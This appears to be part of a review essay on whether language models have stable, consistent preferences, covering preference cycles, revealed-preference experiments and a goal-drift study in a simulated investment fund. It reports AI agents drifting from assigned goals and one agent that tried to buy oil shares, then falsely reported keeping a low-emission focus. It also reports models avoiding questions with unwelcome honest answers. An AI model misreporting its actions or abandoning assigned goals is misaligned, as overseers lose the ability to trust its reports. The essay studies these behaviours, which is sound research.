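The evidence is mixed on whether wording changes models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed across seven languages, typing errors, different labels and rephrased questions. But *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of each model's choices. Both results could be right, because a correlation over hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on the large differences, while the options in a dilemma are close, so a small shift can reverse the choice. Grammar may also matter, since in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), models seemed more strongly drawn to the first option when prompts were phrased as commands.

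### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption by having each model repeatedly compare every pair in lists of 50 items. If there is one ranking with independent noise, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than noise would explain, and the violations persisted when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

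One task used dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Voting can produce the same pattern. Suppose three voters rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, although every voter is consistent. Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model similarly contains several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. For the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, but five was the most the method allowed, and the method was less reliable at five in trials on artificial data.

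A model doesn't necessarily have several sets of values just because it takes several rankings to describe its choices. About three rankings were also needed to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main one put it 41st. This is confusion about a fact, so it is a problem of identification rather than values.

The models also made each comparison in a separate run, so the results do not show that a model would follow one ranking throughout a single run. If a model adopts a role in each conversation, as the role-play view suggests, the cycles should mostly disappear when it makes all its comparisons in the same conversation.

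### Choices with consequences

When a model chooses between two descriptions, nothing follows from its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. Given two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, models were more likely to pick the shorter one if the work was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The gap between a model's most and least favoured types of question typically implied that it would choose the favourite over the least favoured 97% of the time.

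More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles for questions. Part of this trend came from weaker models that tended to pick the option in the same position regardless of what the options were. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for workplace tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from no trend. Wang and colleagues prefer to include those models, arguing that their choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but the greater consistency of more capable models may then partly reflect less position bias rather than better-organised preferences.

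Having to do the work is a burden for a person, but it is not clear that it is one for a model. Better evidence would be that a preference measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better when promised an outcome they had ranked highly. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it.

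*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questionnaires with their choices in strategic games. It finds that the models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in their answers than their choices implied. Experiments have shown that people's answers to such questionnaires help predict how they play, so models seem less consistent than people in this respect.

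A choice can also look inconsistent because the observer is wrong about the model's beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a diagnosis. They then worked out which weights on the possible outcomes would best explain the diagnoses. Suppose that missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and that the model cannot defer the decision. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, the model should diagnose the disease whenever 4p > 1 − p, which is when p is above 20%. A model that puts the probability at 30% and diagnoses the disease is consistent with those weights. It would be inconsistent if the two errors were equally bad, because the threshold would then be 50%.

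The models, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, made substantially but not perfectly consistent choices. All of them were poor at describing the costs that explained those choices.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reached a more negative conclusion. They told eight models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, but attached a consequence to one of the numbers. For example, choosing 3 might lead to the model's shutdown, with a severity from 0 to 10. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, only five met their standard for coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off. But a model that chooses 3 every time is consistent and follows its instructions. The 26 cases show that models often did not weigh the consequence against the points, not that their choices were chaotic. The unstable switching they found in 45.8% of combinations is better evidence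 of inconsistency.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

A system that pursues a goal also has to keep pursuing it over time. In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. News stories and emails from colleagues then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to change. In other runs, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters, then return to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a certain size.

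The main drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal drops under these pressures. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to make a profit. Telling an agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

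That emphasis was not enough to prevent drift after a long period of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 such runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. The other three models drifted substantially. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell shares than by buying the wrong ones.

At the end of each of these runs, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was generally following. Agents whose trades had drifted more were more likely to describe their goal as profit or as a mixture of profit and low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave either answer. GPT-4o, however, reported a changed goal less often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it drifted about as much.

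In one transcript, an agent's words did not match its actions. The agent was supposed to cut emissions, but it tried to put 25% of its budget into each of two oil companies. The purchases failed only because the shares were not on offer that quarter. The agent then reported that its investments had kept to the fund's low-emission focus.

Arike and colleagues tested possible causes of agents' drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with repeated nonsense, agents drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. The researchers take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. An agent that keeps its old shares for this reason resembles a rat that keeps pressing a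 lever out of habit. But habit does not explain why GPT-4o mini often said that profit was its goal. It may have inferred this goal from the record of its actions, which would be a failure of identification.

A drifting agent may still have a stable goal. The most effective emails appealed to helpfulness, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. An agent whose underlying aim was to be helpful could have kept that aim throughout and changed its mind only about what would help.

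### What the instability points to

People are inconsistent too. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles form predictable cycles, and survey researchers have long known that the order and number of answer options affect what people say. But there is no good figure for how models compare with people on these tests. Wang and colleagues did not test any people. Chawla and colleagues found that human answers to the car dilemmas needed between two and three rankings, fewer than DeepSeek-R1 14B and more than Gemma 4 31B. However, those answers came from many people, each of whom may have been consistent.

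Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries' answers. This comparison is rough and does not show how much the same changes would affect a person, but it means that answers in a single format are a poor guide to a model's opinions.

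Poor measurement explains much of the instability, since averaging over both orders of the options and excluding neutral answers each make models look more consistent. It does not explain the violations that remained when Chawla and colleagues fixed the wording and order. Those violations could mean that a model has several sets of preferences, but unstable beliefs could also produce them. In other cases the model seems to have no preference, as when its answer depends only on which option comes first.

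All three explanations can be true of the same model. It may choose one kind of question over another almost every time, rank jokes differently between runs, and have no preference between a car and $3,000. Cherniak's minimal rationality allows for this, because it requires only some of an agent's choices to fit its desires. A utility function fitted to all 500 outcomes hides these differences, because it assigns a number to every outcome whether or not the model has a settled preference about it.
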